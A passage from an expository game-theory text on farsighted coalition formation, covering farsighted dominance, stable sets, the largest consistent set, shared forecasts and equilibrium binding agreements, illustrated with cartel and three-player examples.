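*Distributed Long-Term Base Station Clustering in Cellular Networks using Coalition Formation* (Brandt, Mochaourab and Bengtsson, 2016) compares its results with the global optimum, which the 17-link simulation did not do. Its base stations move individually, and it accounts for the time needed to measure the radio channels. The total data rate was generally within 10% of the optimum. By contrast, individual moves did worst in the 17-link simulation, and in the eight-link simulations a method based on individual stability did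 only slightly better than no cooperation. How close individual moves come to the optimum evidently depends on the network.

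## What changes when players look more than one move ahead?

When any firm is free to leave the three-firm cartel, a nearsighted firm leaves to earn 16 instead of 12. Ray and Vohra call the 16 "not a sustainable gain", because the remaining pair then breaks up and all three firms end up with 9. A farsighted firm judges a move by where the whole sequence ends, so it would stay in the cartel.

Foresight can also make a player accept a move that he would otherwise refuse. Xue (1996), in *Coalitional Stability in Strategic Situations*, gives an example with two players and three states, shown here with Ray and Vohra's payoffs:

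| State | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Possible move |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | Player 1 can move to b |
| b | 0 | 0 | Player 2 can move to c |
| c | 10 | 10 | None |

Moving from a to b would cut player 1's payoff from 1 to 0, so he stays in a if he looks only one move ahead. If he is farsighted, he moves to b, because he knows that player 2 will then want to go on to c, where they both get 10.

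### Farsighted dominance

To define dominance for farsighted players, we replace the single move with a chain of moves. Structure B farsightedly dominates structure A if there are structures

A = C₀, C₁, C₂, …, C_m = B

and groups of players T₁, …, T_m such that, at every step k:

- T_k can turn C_(k−1) into C_k with a single allowed deviation, and
- u_i(B) > u_i(C_(k−1)) for every player i in T_k.

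Each player who moves compares the structure in place at his turn with the final structure B, ignoring what he gets immediately after his move. In Xue's example, c farsightedly dominates a because player 1 gets 10 in c and only 1 in a, and player 2 gets 10 in c and 0 in b. Ray and Vohra trace the idea to Harsanyi and its formal statement to Chwe. In *Farsighted Coalitional Stability* (1993), coalitions consider the reaction to their move, the reaction to that reaction, "and so on, without limit". The definition is optimistic because one favourable chain of moves is enough, even if later players could take a different route.

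We can apply this to the three firms under the rules that kept nearsighted firms cycling. Members can leave a coalition freely, those left behind stay together at first, and any number of coalitions can merge. Suppose the firms are in {1, 23}. Firm 1, which earns 16, would veto a merger with the other two, but it can't stop firm 2 from leaving firm 3. Firm 2 earns 8 and leaves because it expects to end up with 12. Now all three firms earn 9, and firm 1 wants to form the cartel as much as the others do. So {123} farsightedly dominates {1, 23}, even though firm 1 prefers {1, 23} and could block a direct merger.

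A chain may consist of a single move. Farsighted dominance therefore includes every case of ordinary dominance in which all the deviators gain, and it can only add to the ways of upsetting a structure. In particular, {1, 23} still dominates {123}, because firm 1 can get there in one move and prefers 16 to 12. The full list is short:

| Structure | Structures that farsightedly dominate it |
|---|---|
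| {123} | The three structures with a pair |
| Any structure with a pair | {1, 2, 3} and {123} |
| {1, 2, 3} | {123} |

Every structure has at least one other that farsightedly dominates it, so no structure would be stable under the old test, which requires that nothing domin
 it. The same is true with nearsighted firms. The new dominance relation captures the deviation that foresight adds in Xue's example, but not the one that foresight removes in the cartel.

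### Stability for a whole set at once

Firm 1's plan to leave for 16 shouldn't count against the cartel, because {1, 23} won't last. But to reason this way, we need a way to tell which structures last. The structure {1, 23} fails to last only if the threat against it is credible, which depends on whether the structure that threat leads to would itself last. Vohra and Ray (2018), in *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set*, point out that checking one more round of threats doesn't remove this circularity.

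Von Neumann and Morgenstern's stable set deals with it by judging all the structures together. A set Z of structures is stable if it meets two conditions:

- Internal stability: no structure in Z dominates another structure in Z.
- External stability: for every structure outside Z, some structure in Z dominates it.

We have to propose a whole set of structures and then check both conditions, whereas for the core we can test each structure on its own. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought of such a set as a "standard of behavior." Once everyone accepts it, no accepted outcome can overturn another, and for any outcome outside the set, some accepted outcome can overturn it.

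When nearsighted firms can leave coalitions freely but can merge only two coalitions at a time, the only deviation-proof structure is {1, 2, 3}, but the stable set also contains the cartel, {123}. The set is internally stable because neither structure dominates the other, and externally stable because {1, 2, 3} dominates every structure with a pair. A firm would still gain by leaving the cartel to form {1, 23}, but this doesn't violate internal stability because {1, 23} is outside the set.

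A stable set must contain every undominated structure, because a structure can be left out only if a member of the set dominates it. The set can also contain a dominated structure, as long as every structure that dominates it is outside the set.

### Harsanyi's objection

A player may want to move to a structure precisely because it won't last. Harsanyi (1974) argued in *An Equilibrium-Point Interpretation of Stable Sets and a Proposed Alternative Definition* that von Neumann and Morgenstern had neglected the "destabilizing effect of indirect dominance relations".

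The objection is clearer if we change Xue's example so that player 1 gets 5 in b instead of 0. Even a nearsighted player 1 would then move from a to b. Yet with ordinary dominance the only stable set is {a, c}. State b is out because c dominates it, and a is in because only b dominates it. State a therefore counts as stable despite the 5 player 1 could get in b, on the grounds that player 2 would then move to c. But player 1 gets 10 in c, so the move that is supposed to deter him gives him another reason to leave a.

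In the original example, where player 1 gets 0 from b, the stable set is also {a, c}, and the objection is again that he stays in a only because he doesn't look past b.

Harsanyi's remedy was the farsighted stable set, which keeps the two conditions but replaces ordinary dominance with farsighted dominance. In either version of Xue's example, this set is {c}, because chains of moves lead from both a and b to c. The set {a, c} is therefore no longer internally stable.

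To see why this answers the objection in general, suppose a group T moves from a structure A in the farsighted stable set Z to another structure W.

1. If W is in Z, then W doesn't farsightedly dominate A, by internal stability. So at least one member of T doesn't gain.
2. If W is outside Z, then by external stability there is a chain from W to some structure B in Z that farsightedly dominates W.
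3. If every member of T preferred B to A, we could put T's move at the front of that chain. B would then farsightedly dominate A, which internal stability rules out.

So whenever the players return to the set by a chain like this, at least one of the original deviators ends up no better off than before.

Harsanyi's main proposal also required every move in the chain to immediately benefit the players who made it, a requirement he relaxed only at the end of his paper. Under that requirement, player 1 would stay at *a* in Xue's original example, because his first step would lower his payoff by 1. Ray and Vohra think Harsanyi was right to drop the requirement. In *The Farsighted Stable Set* (Ray and Vohra, 2013), they suggest that if payoffs along the way do matter, it is better to count all of them.

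The farsighted stable set describes players patient enough to ignore the payoffs they get on the way to the final outcome. To see how patient player 1 must be to move, suppose players receive a payoff every period and value next period's payoff at δ times the same payoff today. If player 1 stays in a, he gets 1 in every period, which is worth 1/(1 − δ). If he moves, he gets 0 once and then 10 in every later period, which is worth 10δ/(1 − δ). He therefore moves if δ is greater than 0.1. In Xue's version, c gives each player only 2, so δ has to be greater than 0.5.

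### The three firms again

Looking more than one move ahead matters most for the firms when any number of coalitions can merge. Nearsighted firms then have no deviation-proof structure and no stable set, because ordinary dominance is circular. A structure with a pair dominates {123}, which dominates {1, 2, 3}, which dominates any structure with a pair. A stable set containing {123} can't contain either of the other types, so nothing in it dominates {1, 23}. A stable set without {123} needs a structure with a pair to dominate {123}, but then it can't contain {1, 2, 3}, and nothing in it dominates {1, 2, 3}.

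Farsighted firms have exactly one stable set, and it contains only the cartel.

- Internal stability is automatic in a set with one member.
- External stability holds because the three separate firms can merge directly, and from a structure with a pair, one member of the pair can leave before all three merge.

No other set is stable. A set that leaves out {123} would have to include a structure with a pair, since only those dominate {123}. Such a set can't include {1, 2, 3}, and only {123} dominates {1, 2, 3}, so external stability fails. A stable set must therefore include {123}, and it can contain nothing else because {123} farsightedly dominates every other structure.

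In this version, a firm that leaves the cartel ends up with 12, not 9. It gets 16 until the remaining pair breaks up, then 9 until the cartel forms again. Since only the final payoff counts, the firm gains nothing by leaving.

If only two coalitions can merge at a time, separate firms can't get back to the cartel even with foresight, because once two have merged, the third would still refuse to join. The farsighted stable set therefore contains both {123} and {1, 2, 3}, as the nearsighted one did.

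Some games have no farsighted stable set. Ray and Vohra show this with a version of the three-player cycle, in which any two players can pair up and each one's favourite partner prefers someone else. In every pair, one member already has his favourite partner. Only the other member and the player left out want to change, and they would form the next pair in the cycle. Longer chains of moves allow no other changes, so farsighted dominance follows the same cycle as ordinary dominance, and no farsighted stable set exists.

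Less is known about games in which players can divide a coalition's earnings freely. In 1968 Lucas found a ten-player game of this type with no stable set in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. Ray and Vohra show that this game does have a farsighted stable set, and they conjecture that every game of this type has one.

### What a group may do to outsiders

A deviating group's power to impose outcomes on everyone else matters much more when players look ahead. A nearsighted group in a game without externalities cares only about its own payoffs, so theorists did not need to be careful about how they treated everyone else's. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's definition lets a group move to any division of the total earnings in which it takes no more than it could earn by itself. Taken literally, this also lets the group choose the outsiders' payoffs. Harsanyi kept this feature, and Ray and Vohra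 show that it leads to strange results.

Their example has four players. Any two of players 1, 2 and 3 are worth 2 together, all three are worth 6, and a single player is worth nothing. Player 4 adds nothing to any coalition. Suppose the first three share their 6 equally, so the payoffs are (2, 2, 2, 0). Under Harsanyi's rules, player 4 can start a chain that gets him 4:

| Who moves | New payoffs | Why they move |
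|---|---|---|
| Player 4 | (6, 0, 0, 0) | He has 0 and will end up with 4 |
| Player 2 | (0, 0, 0, 6) | He has 0 and will end up with 1 |
| Players 1 and 2 | (1, 1, 0, 4) | They have 0 and will end up with 1 each |

The outcome (1, 1, 0, 4) forms a farsighted stable set by itself. But the chain makes sense only if player 4, who contributes nothing, can order player 1 to take all the money from the other two.

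Ray and Vohra therefore restrict reachability. When a group forms, coalitions that lose no members stay together and keep their payoffs, while the new group can divide its own worth freely. The strange outcome (1, 1, 0, 4) is then no longer stable by itself. Suppose players 1 and 2 are together with 1 each, and players 3 and 4 are alone with nothing. Only player 4 would gain by moving to (1, 1, 0, 4), and he cannot earn 4 alone.

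With the same restriction, the equal split (2, 2, 2, 0) does form a farsighted stable set, and even a player who is content where he is can't prevent it. If player 1 is in a pair with player 2 and takes the pair's whole payoff of 2, he would get no more from an equal three-way split. But player 2 can leave him with nothing, and player 1 will then agree to share the 6. Firm 2 brought firm 1 back into the cartel in the same way.

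Ray and Vohra prove a more general result for games without externalities. If a division of the grand coalition's earnings gives every smaller group strictly more than it could earn on its own, that division forms a farsighted stable set by itself. This is surprising because such a division is in the core, which is a test for nearsighted players.

These complications arise only when players can choose how to divide their earnings. If the coalition structure fixes everyone's payoff, as in the three-firm market with equal sharing, a deviating group has no payoffs to assign. Diamantoudi and Xue study such games, using stable sets of coalition structures and letting any group deviate.

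### When coalitions can only break up

So far we have had to propose a set and check it. Sometimes we can instead build the set step by step. Ray and Vohra's procedure goes as follows:

1. Label a structure stable if nothing farsightedly dominates it.
2. Label a structure unstable if one already labelled stable farsightedly dominates it.
3. Label a structure stable if every structure that farsightedly dominates it is already labelled unstable.
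4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new labels appear.

The structures labelled stable make up the farsighted core. If every structure receives a label, the farsighted core is also the only farsighted stable set, because any such set must contain the structures from step 1, exclude those from step 2, and so on through the list.

The procedure can't start for the three firms when any number of coalitions can merge, because each structure is farsightedly dominated by another. The farsighted core is therefore empty, although {123} forms a farsighted stable set. But when the only possible deviations are internal, meaning that part of a coalition breaks off and nobody merges, the procedure always labels every structure. Each move increases the number of coalitions, so no chain can return to an earlier structure. We can therefore start with the structure in which everyone is alone, which nobody can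 leave, and work back towards the grand coalition, labelling each structure after all those that could follow it.

In Ray and Vohra's *Equilibrium Binding Agreements* (1997), all the players begin in one negotiation room. Any group can leave for a room of its own, but it can't come back or join anyone from another room.

For three firms, {1, 2, 3} is stable because nobody can leave it. A structure with a pair is unstable because either member of the pair prefers a payoff of 9 to 8. The cartel is stable because only the structures with a pair farsightedly dominate it, and those structures are unstable.

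Four firms make a better illustration. With the same costs and demand as before, m coalitions earn 144/(m + 1)² each. The 15 structures fall into five types, listed here in an order that lets us label each one in turn:

| Coalition sizes | Profit per firm | What happens if a firm leaves | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5.76 | No firm can leave | Stable |
| 2, 1, 1 | 4.50 in the pair, 9 alone | A member of the pair gets 5.76 | Unstable |
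| 3, 1 | 5.33 in the trio, 16 alone | A member of the trio gets 9 at first and ends with 5.76 | Unstable |
| 2, 2 | 8 | It gets 9 at first and ends with 5.76 | Stable |
| 4 | 9 | It gets 16 at first and ends with 5.76 | Stable |

Two pairs can last, although any of the four firms would earn more immediately by leaving its partner. If one did, the other pair would break up too, because its members would earn 4.50 each if they stayed together and could get 5.76 by separating. The full cartel survives for a similar reason, since a firm that leaves it starts a series of breakups that ends only when all four are separate. Two firms could leave together and stop at two pairs, but they would each earn 8 instead of 9.

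In a trio, by contrast, a firm leaves even though it knows that the remaining pair will break up, because it expects to end with 5.76, more than the 5.33 it gets in the trio. So firms with foresight stay only if the end of the process is no better for them than the beginning.

This reasoning depends on externalities. Ray and Vohra prove that in a game without them, the farsighted core is the same as the ordinary core if only internal deviations are possible and any part of a coalition can break off and divide its earnings as it likes. If some group in a coalition can do better by leaving, there is such a group with no smaller group of the same kind inside it. This group can choose a division that none of its own members will want to upset. Other coalitions may still break up afterwards, but that doesn't affect the group's payoff, so looking ahead gives its members no reason to stay.

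### Three politicians

Foresight can matter without such externalities if some groups aren't allowed to leave. Ray and Vohra show this with a 2008 model of political power by Acemoglu and colleagues. Three players have powers of 4, 5 and 6 and begin as a ruling coalition. Part of the ruling coalition can take over and expel the rest if it has more than half of the coalition's total power. The members of the ruling coalition then share a payoff of 1 in proportion to their power, and anyone outside it gets 0.

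| Ruling coalition | Player 1 (power 4) | Player 2 (power 5) | Player 3 (power 6) | Who can take over next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} together | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.40 | Any two players |
| Players 1 and 2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0 | Player 2 |
| Players 1 and 3 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 | Player 3 |
| Players 2 and 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Player 3 |

The total power is 15, so taking over the full coalition requires more than 7.5, which any two players have together but no player has alone. Both members of any pair would gain immediately by expelling the third, so three nearsighted players wouldn't stay together.

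With farsighted players, the coalition of all three is stable. It is in the farsighted core, although it is not in the ordinary core. Coalitions can only shrink here, so we can again work backwards. A player who rules alone gets 1, and nobody can remove him. In a coalition of two, the stronger player has more than half the power and expels the weaker one to raise his own payoff to 1, so all three pairs are unstable. If two members of the full coalition took over, the weaker of the two would then be expelled and get 0, so he refuses to take part. The stronger one cannot take over without him, since even player 3 has a power of only 6 and would need more than 7.5.

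Whether the weaker member refuses depends on his patience. If player 1 helps player 2 expel player 3, he gets 4/9 for one period and nothing after. If he refuses, he gets 4/15 in every period, which is worth (4/15)/(1 − δ). The takeover is better for him only if δ is less than 0.4, meaning he values a payoff in the next period at less than 40% of the same payoff now.

The outcome also depends on the exact distribution of power. Suppose player 1's power rises from 4 to 5, so that players 1 and 2 are equally strong. Together they have 10 out of 16, enough to remove player 3, and doing so would raise each one's payoff from 5/16 to 1/2. They can now do this safely, because each would have exactly half of the pair's power and neither could expel the other. Player 3 is therefore removed even though he is the strongest of the three.

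## How should a farsighted player predict what others will do?

Farsighted dominance can make a player too optimistic about what others will do after his move. It requires only one favourable chain of moves, even if a later player in that chain would prefer a different move.

Ray and Vohra illustrate this by adding a fourth state to Xue's example. As before, player 1 can move from a, where both players get 1, to b, where both get 0. Player 2 can now move from b to either c or d, and nobody can leave those two states. There are two versions:

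| Version | Payoffs in c (player 1, player 2) | Payoffs in d (player 1, player 2) | Player 2's best move from b | Player 1's best choice in a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10, 10 | 0, 20 | To d | Stay |
| Second | 10, 20 | 0, 10 | To c | Move to b |

In the first version, c farsightedly dominates a, because player 1 prefers c to a and player 2 prefers c to b. The only farsighted stable set is therefore {c, d}, which leaves out a. But if player 1 left a, player 2 would choose d, where player 2 gets 20 and player 1 gets 0 instead of 1. In the second version, the farsighted stable set is again {c, d}, but here player 1 is right to leave a.

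With externalities, any group that breaks away has to predict how the other players will regroup, which Ray and Vohra call the "prediction problem". The gamma and delta rules assume an answer, while the methods below are attempts to derive the other players' behaviour from those players' own interests.

### Assuming the worst

Chwe takes the opposite view from farsighted dominance, and lets one bad continuation deter a move. A set Z of states is consistent if it contains exactly the states x that pass the following test. For every move that a group S could make from x to another state y, there is a state z in Z such that:

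- z is either y itself or a state that farsightedly dominates y, and
- at least one member of S gets no more in z than in x.

One consistent set contains all the others, and Chwe calls it the largest consistent set. If the number of states is finite, we can find it by elimination. We start with all the states, delete every state from which some group has a move that no remaining state deters, and repeat until no more states can be deleted.

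In both versions of the example, c and d survive because nobody can leave them. State b does not survive because player 2 gains by moving to c or d. State a survives because player 1 might end up in d with 0. The largest consistent set is therefore {a, c, d} in both versions. This is sensible in the first version but not in the second, where player 2 would have to give up 10 for player 1 to end up in d.

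The method works well for the three-firm market when members can leave freely, those left behind stay together at first, and any number of coalitions can merge. The first round deletes every structure with a pair, because a member of the pair who leaves will end up with 9 or 12 instead of 8. It doesn't delete {1, 2, 3}, because if the three firms merged, one might then leave the cartel, and the other two would get 8 instead of 9. But the first round has deleted the structures with a pair that this threat relies on, so the second round deletes {1, 2, 3} and leaves only the cartel.

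The largest consistent set also makes a prediction in the three-player cycle, where no farsighted stable set exists. In {12, 3}, player 1 would rather be with player 3, but is deterred because player 3 might then leave him for player 2. The same risk deters players in the other two structures with a pair, so the set contains all three. The set is never empty when there are finitely many states. Béal, Durieu and Solal (2007), in *Farsighted Coalitional Stability in TU-games*, prove that it is also never empty in games without externalities where players can divide a coalition's earnings freely.

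The price is that the set can include too much. Vartiainen (2011), in *Dynamic coalitional equilibrium*, describes Chwe's aim as ruling out only those states that could not possibly be stable. A four-player example from Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2010), in *Coalition Formation among Farsighted Agents*, shows how much can remain:

| Coalition sizes | Payoff per player |
|---|---|
| 4 | 6 |
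| 3, 1 | 4 in the trio, 8 alone |
| 2, 2 | 5 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 3 in the pair, 5.5 alone |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3.5 |

The structure {12, 34} is in the largest consistent set, although all four players could merge and get 6 instead of 5. They don't merge because one of them might then leave to earn 8, and the other three would get only 4.

### Sets that players return to

Herings and colleagues propose a different solution, which they call a farsightedly stable set. Despite the similar name, it is not the same as the farsighted stable set. A set P of coalition structures qualifies if it meets three conditions:

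1. If a group moves from a structure in P to one outside, some farsighted chain leads back to a structure in P where the group's members do not all do at least as well as before with at least one doing better.
2. From every structure outside P, some farsighted chain leads into P.
3. No smaller set inside P meets the first two conditions.

Such a set always exists when there are finitely many structures. The set of all structures meets the first two conditions because no structure lies outside it. If a smaller set inside it also meets them, we switch to that one, and we repeat this until no smaller set does. Every farsighted stable set also qualifies, so the new concept keeps the old answers and adds some where no farsighted stable set exists. In the three-player cycle, any two of the three structures with a pair form a farsightedly stable set.

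This works because the definition drops the requirement that no member of the set dominate another. Players in one of the two chosen structures may therefore want to move to the other. The definition also offers no way to choose among the three possible sets.

In the four-player example, each farsightedly stable set contains a single structure, either the grand coalition or one of the four structures with a trio. The two pairs that survived Chwe's test do not appear in any of them.

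For the three firms, the cartel is a farsightedly stable set by itself. Herings and colleagues list the other four structures together as a second such set, but that set is not minimal because {1, 23} and {1, 2, 3} are enough. Firm 1 can leave the cartel to create {1, 23}, and a member of any other pair can leave to create {1, 2, 3}. The first condition also holds. For example, if the three separate firms merged, firm 1 might leave, and firms 2 and 3 would then get 8 instead of 9. There are three such two-member sets, one for each possible lone firm.

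The first condition is pessimistic because one bad continuation deters a group from leaving the set, while the second is optimistic because one good chain into the set is enough to satisfy it. In the example with c and d, the second condition makes {c, d} the only farsightedly stable set in both versions, so player 1 still leaves a even when player 2 will choose d.

### Judging whole paths

Player 1's mistake in the first version is to rely on a path that player 2 would not follow. Xue (1998), in *Coalitional stability under perfect foresight*, argues that Harsanyi and Chwe both overlooked such departures. He therefore tests paths instead of states. A "standard of behaviour" lists the stable paths from each state. A path is on the list if and only if no group would leave it at any point, given the paths the list allows after the group leaves.

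In the first version, the path from b to c is unstable because player 2 can go to d instead. The only stable path from b leads to d, so player 1 is right to stay in a. In the second version, the only stable path from b leads to c, so player 1 is right to move.

However, several stable paths may follow a departure, and we must then choose again between optimism and pessimism. *Rational expectations and farsighted stability* (Dutta and Vohra, 2017) gives an example with two states, a and b, from which players can move to c. From c, player 3 can move to d or e and is indifferent between them. One player leaves a hoping that player 3 will choose e, and another leaves b hoping that he will choose d, but they can't both be right. Both players leave under Xue's optimistic standard and stay under his conservative one.

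There may also be no stable path at all. Ray and Vohra give an example with three players, shown here with the last two states relabelled:

| State | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 | Player 1 to b |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | Players 2 and 3 together to c or d |
| c | 10 | 5 | 5 | None |
| d | 0 | 1 | 1 | Player 2 to e, player 3 to f |
| e | 0 | 20 | 10 | None |
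| f | 0 | 10 | 20 | None |

From d, player 3 would interrupt a move to e, and player 2 would interrupt a move to f. Staying in d is also unstable, because both want to leave. With no stable path from d, players 2 and 3 have nothing to compare with c, so the path from a through b to c counts as stable. Yet each would get at least 10 after moving to d and only 5 in c. They should therefore choose d, which would leave player 1 with 0, so player 1 should stay in a.

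Path stability is more closely linked to equilibrium in infinitely repeated games. Ali and Liu (2026) show in *On Conservative Stable Standard of Behavior and Perfect Coalitional Equilibrium* that the paths their coalitional equilibrium supports form the largest conservative standard within a certain class.

### A shared forecast

Dutta and Vohra return to stable sets of states but add a forecast that all the players share. For every state, it specifies either that nobody will move or which group will move and where. The stable states are those where nobody moves. The forecast must satisfy three conditions:

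- If nobody is due to move, no group can make a move that the forecast shows will end better for all its members.
- If a group is due to move, the forecast leads to a stable state, and everyone who moves along the way prefers that state to the one he moves from.
- A group that is due to move has no other move that the forecast shows will end better for all its members.

Dutta and Vohra call the third condition maximality. It requires player 2 to choose d in the first version of the example, so player 1 stays in a, and to choose c in the second, so player 1 moves. The shared forecast also removes the conflicting hopes about player 3. If everyone expects him to choose d, a is stable and b is not, while if everyone expects e, b is stable and a is not. The theory allows either forecast, but not a mixture of the two.

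For the three firms with free exit and mergers of any size, only the cartel is stable under any such forecast. Suppose the cartel isn't stable. The forecast must then lead from it to a stable structure with a pair, because no other structure farsightedly dominates the cartel. But if {1, 2, 3} were stable, a member of that pair would leave. If {1, 2, 3} weren't stable, the forecast would have to lead from it to the cartel, which we assumed is not stable either. So the cartel must be stable. No other structure can be, because a firm would want to leave the cartel if a structure with a pair were stable, and three separate firms would want to merge.

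Dutta and Vohra prove that a farsighted stable set meets their conditions whenever all its members give the same payoffs. As Ray and Vohra point out, the route the players take then doesn't matter, because every route into the set leads to the same payoffs.

When the payoffs differ, a shared forecast can change the answer considerably. Suppose player 1 can earn 1 with player 2, with player 3 or with both, while players 2 and 3 earn nothing without him. In one farsighted stable set, player 1 always gets 0.4 and the other two share the remaining 0.6 in any way. This set has to dominate both of the following outcomes:

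- From (0.6, 0.4, 0), players 2 and 3 break away together, which leaves everyone with nothing. All three then agree on (0.4, 0.5, 0.1).
- From (0.6, 0, 0.4), players 2 and 3 make the same move, but all three then agree on (0.4, 0.1, 0.5).

Players 2 and 3 can't both get more than 0.4 out of 0.6, so the same breakdown has to lead to different agreements, which Dutta and Vohra's conditions rule out. One set that satisfies these conditions has just three divisions: (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.7, 0, 0.3). Everyone expects the first of these divisions after a breakdown.

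### Who may interrupt

Maximality considers only the group due to move, but one of its members might do better by moving alone. In an example of Xue's that Vartiainen discusses, player 1 can move from a, with payoffs (6, 0), to b, with (7, 4). From b, the two players can move together to d, with (10, 5), or player 2 can move alone to c, with (5, 10). If player 1 predicts that they will move together, he leaves a, and maximality holds because the pair has only one move. But player 2 would rather move alone to c, which would leave player 1 with 5 instead of the 6 he gets at a, so player 1 should stay at a.

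Dutta and Vohra's strong maximality therefore lets any group that includes at least one of the expected movers interrupt. This fixes the example, but a forecast that satisfies strong maximality may not exist. Suppose any two of three players can leave a state for good, and their preferences form the usual cycle. Whichever pair is due to leave, one of its members would rather leave with the third player. All three can't stay either, because any pair gains by leaving. Ordinary maximality allows a forecast in which any one of the pairs leaves. But even an ordinary maximal forecast doesn't always exist, and there is none in the original three-player cycle, where players can keep changing partners.

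Vohra and Ray go further and let any group interrupt, including one with none of the expected movers. They also let the forecast depend on history, so players may expect different things in the same state if they reached it in different ways. They prove that in games without externalities, every farsighted stable set with two properties survives this test. Property A applies when some player j gets more in one state in the set, B, than in another, A. The set must then contain a state, possibly A itself, that gives j no more than A does and everyone else at least as much as B does, so j can be denied the gain without hurting the others. Property B requires that no coalition in one state in the set could have formed by itself and made all its members better off than they are in another state in the set.

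The set in which player 1 always gets 0.4 has both properties. If player 2 tries to get more, the others can respond with a division that gives the money to player 3 instead. So the disagreement about this set is about whether expectations may depend on history. It seems reasonable for them to do so when the players remember who broke off the talks. But the theory then has to explain how everyone comes to expect the same response to each history.

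### Payoffs in real time

A more explicit approach follows the players from one period to the next. Konishi and Ray proposed such a model in 2003. In every period, each player receives the payoff of the current state, and the process determines which state comes next, possibly at random. A player's value is the expected discounted sum

V_i = E[u_i(x₀) + δu_i(x₁) + δ²u_i(x₂) + …],

where x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on are the states in successive periods. In equilibrium, a group moves only if no member would do better by staying, and it has no other move that would be better for all its members.

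Ray and Vohra add a protocol, a rule that determines which group may act in each period. This resolves their three-player example. If players 2 and 3 are equally likely to act first in d, each expects 15 per period after that. They choose d over c if

1 + 15δ/(1 − δ) > 5/(1 − δ),

which holds when δ is greater than 2/7. Player 1 then stays in a. If δ is between 0.1 and 2/7, players 2 and 3 prefer the immediate 5 in c, and player 1 is patient enough to give up 1 now for 10 later. So the same game can end in a or in c, depending on how patient the players are.

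A farsighted stable set may also fail to be stable when players count the payoffs they receive along the way. Suppose a firm leaves the three-firm cartel, the remaining pair breaks up one period later, and the cartel forms again one period after that. The firm gets 16, then 9, then 12 in every later period. Compared with staying, it gains 4 and then loses 3, so its net gain is 4 − 3δ, which is positive however patient the firm is. With this timing, the process can't end at the cartel, even though the cartel by itself is a farsighted stable set. If the cartel instead takes two periods to form again after the pair breaks up, the net gain is 4 − 3δ − 3δ², and a patient firm stays.

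The results therefore depend on timing and on who gets to act, details that the theory of stable sets was meant to avoid. But Ray and Vohra show that the two approaches agree for games with identical players and positive externalities in which coalitions can only break up. If the players are patient enough and there are no coincidental ties, the process stops at exactly the structures in the farsighted core.

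Konishi and Ray prove that an equilibrium process always exists, but it may be random or go on forever. In the three-player cycle, no equilibrium process without memory or chance ends. Suppose the players stop at {12, 3}, and players 1 and 2 return there from {1, 23}. Player 3 would then refuse to leave {13, 2} for {1, 23}, because he would end up alone. So the players would also stop at {13, 2}, and players 1 and 3 would leave {12, 3} to get there.

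Vartiainen lets the moves that players expect depend on earlier moves. The players stay in whichever pair structure they start from. If anyone leaves it for the next structure in the cycle, everyone expects one further move before the players stop again. When players 1 and 3 consider leaving {12, 3} for {13, 2}, player 1 refuses because he knows that player 3 will then join player 2 and leave him alone. Players 2 and 3 would make that second move because both prefer {1, 23} to {13, 2}.

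Vartiainen proves that every game with finitely many states has a deterministic process that always ends, if the process can depend on history. He assumes that players care about their final payoffs rather than discounted ones. Every outcome of such a process belongs to Chwe's largest consistent set, but some members of that set are never outcomes. In one of his games, the largest consistent set has three states, but the process can end only in the one everybody likes best.

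The existence of Vartiainen's process depends on letting only the active group deviate, whereas Xue lets any group deviate. In the example where player 2 would rather go to c alone, Vartiainen's process can still end in d if it starts in b. He suggests also letting any part of the active group deviate, which would rule this out and still guarantee that a process exists. Kimya (2020) instead adds coalitions to games in which players take turns. Players in his model have preferences over whole paths.

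### Payoffs for outsiders

A prediction can also go wrong because the rules give deviators too much power, as when Harsanyi's definition lets a player who contributes nothing dictate everyone's payoffs. Ray and Vohra show that the problem remains when every player contributes something. In their example, three players are worth 6 together. Any pair is worth 3, and a single player is worth nothing. Under Harsanyi's definition, (1, 1, 4) forms a stable set by itself. The players can get there from the equal split (2, 2, 2) as follows:

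| Who moves | New payoffs | Why they move |
|---|---|---|
| Player 3 | (6, 0, 0) | He has 2 and will end up with 4 |
| Player 2 | (0, 0, 6) | He has 0 and will end up with 1 |
| Players 1 and 2 | (1, 1, 4) | They have 0 and will end up with 1 each |

The equal split can't belong to any such set. The three players can't all gain at once when they are dividing the same 6, so the last move must come from a smaller group. But two players would need 4 for their shares, and a pair is worth only 3. Harsanyi's definition excludes the equal split precisely because it gives every pair more than the pair could earn alone.

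Ray and Vohra's restriction, which lets a group choose only its own members' payoffs, reverses both results. The equal split then forms a farsighted stable set by itself, and (1, 1, 4) does not.

The restriction does not settle what happens to players whose partners have just left. For some of their results, Ray and Vohra assume that the remaining members stay together and that their payoffs all rise, all fall or all stay the same. The assumption matters in the game where player 1 always gets 0.4. Suppose player 3 leaves (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), hoping for more. Players 1 and 2 can still earn 1 together, so under the assumption both their payoffs rise, and neither has a reason to help player 3. If player 3 could instead leave player 1 with nothing, player 1 would join him for 0.4, and player 3 would keep the other 0.6.

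## Does foresight lead to efficient coalition structures?

Ray and Vohra found in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements* that well-informed people who can sign binding contracts can fail to reach an efficient agreement, even when there are only three of them. Economists commonly expect such people to succeed. The argument, which goes back to Ronald Coase, is that if a change would benefit everyone, somebody will propose it and the others will sign.

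The argument works with two players. If both prefer being together to being apart, neither has a reason to refuse, because refusing leaves them apart. But with three players, a player who refuses can hope that the other two will cooperate without him.

### Agreements that can only break up

In Ray and Vohra's theory, all the players start together and only internal deviations are possible. A structure Q blocks a structure P if P can break up into Q and three conditions hold:

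1. Q is itself an equilibrium binding agreement.
2. One of the groups that break away, the "leading perpetrator", gets more in Q than in P.
3. If other groups also have to break away, they have a reason to do so. If any of them rejoined their old partners, the result would not be a binding agreement, and Q would block it with one of those groups in the lead.

P is an equilibrium binding agreement if nothing blocks it. As with the farsighted core, we can work back from the structure in which everyone is alone, which always qualifies. If several structures qualify, Ray and Vohra predict the coarsest ones, since the talks begin with everyone together.

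Under these rules a cartel of three or four firms survives, but a cartel of five does not. With the same costs and demand as before, m coalitions again earn 144/(m + 1)² each:

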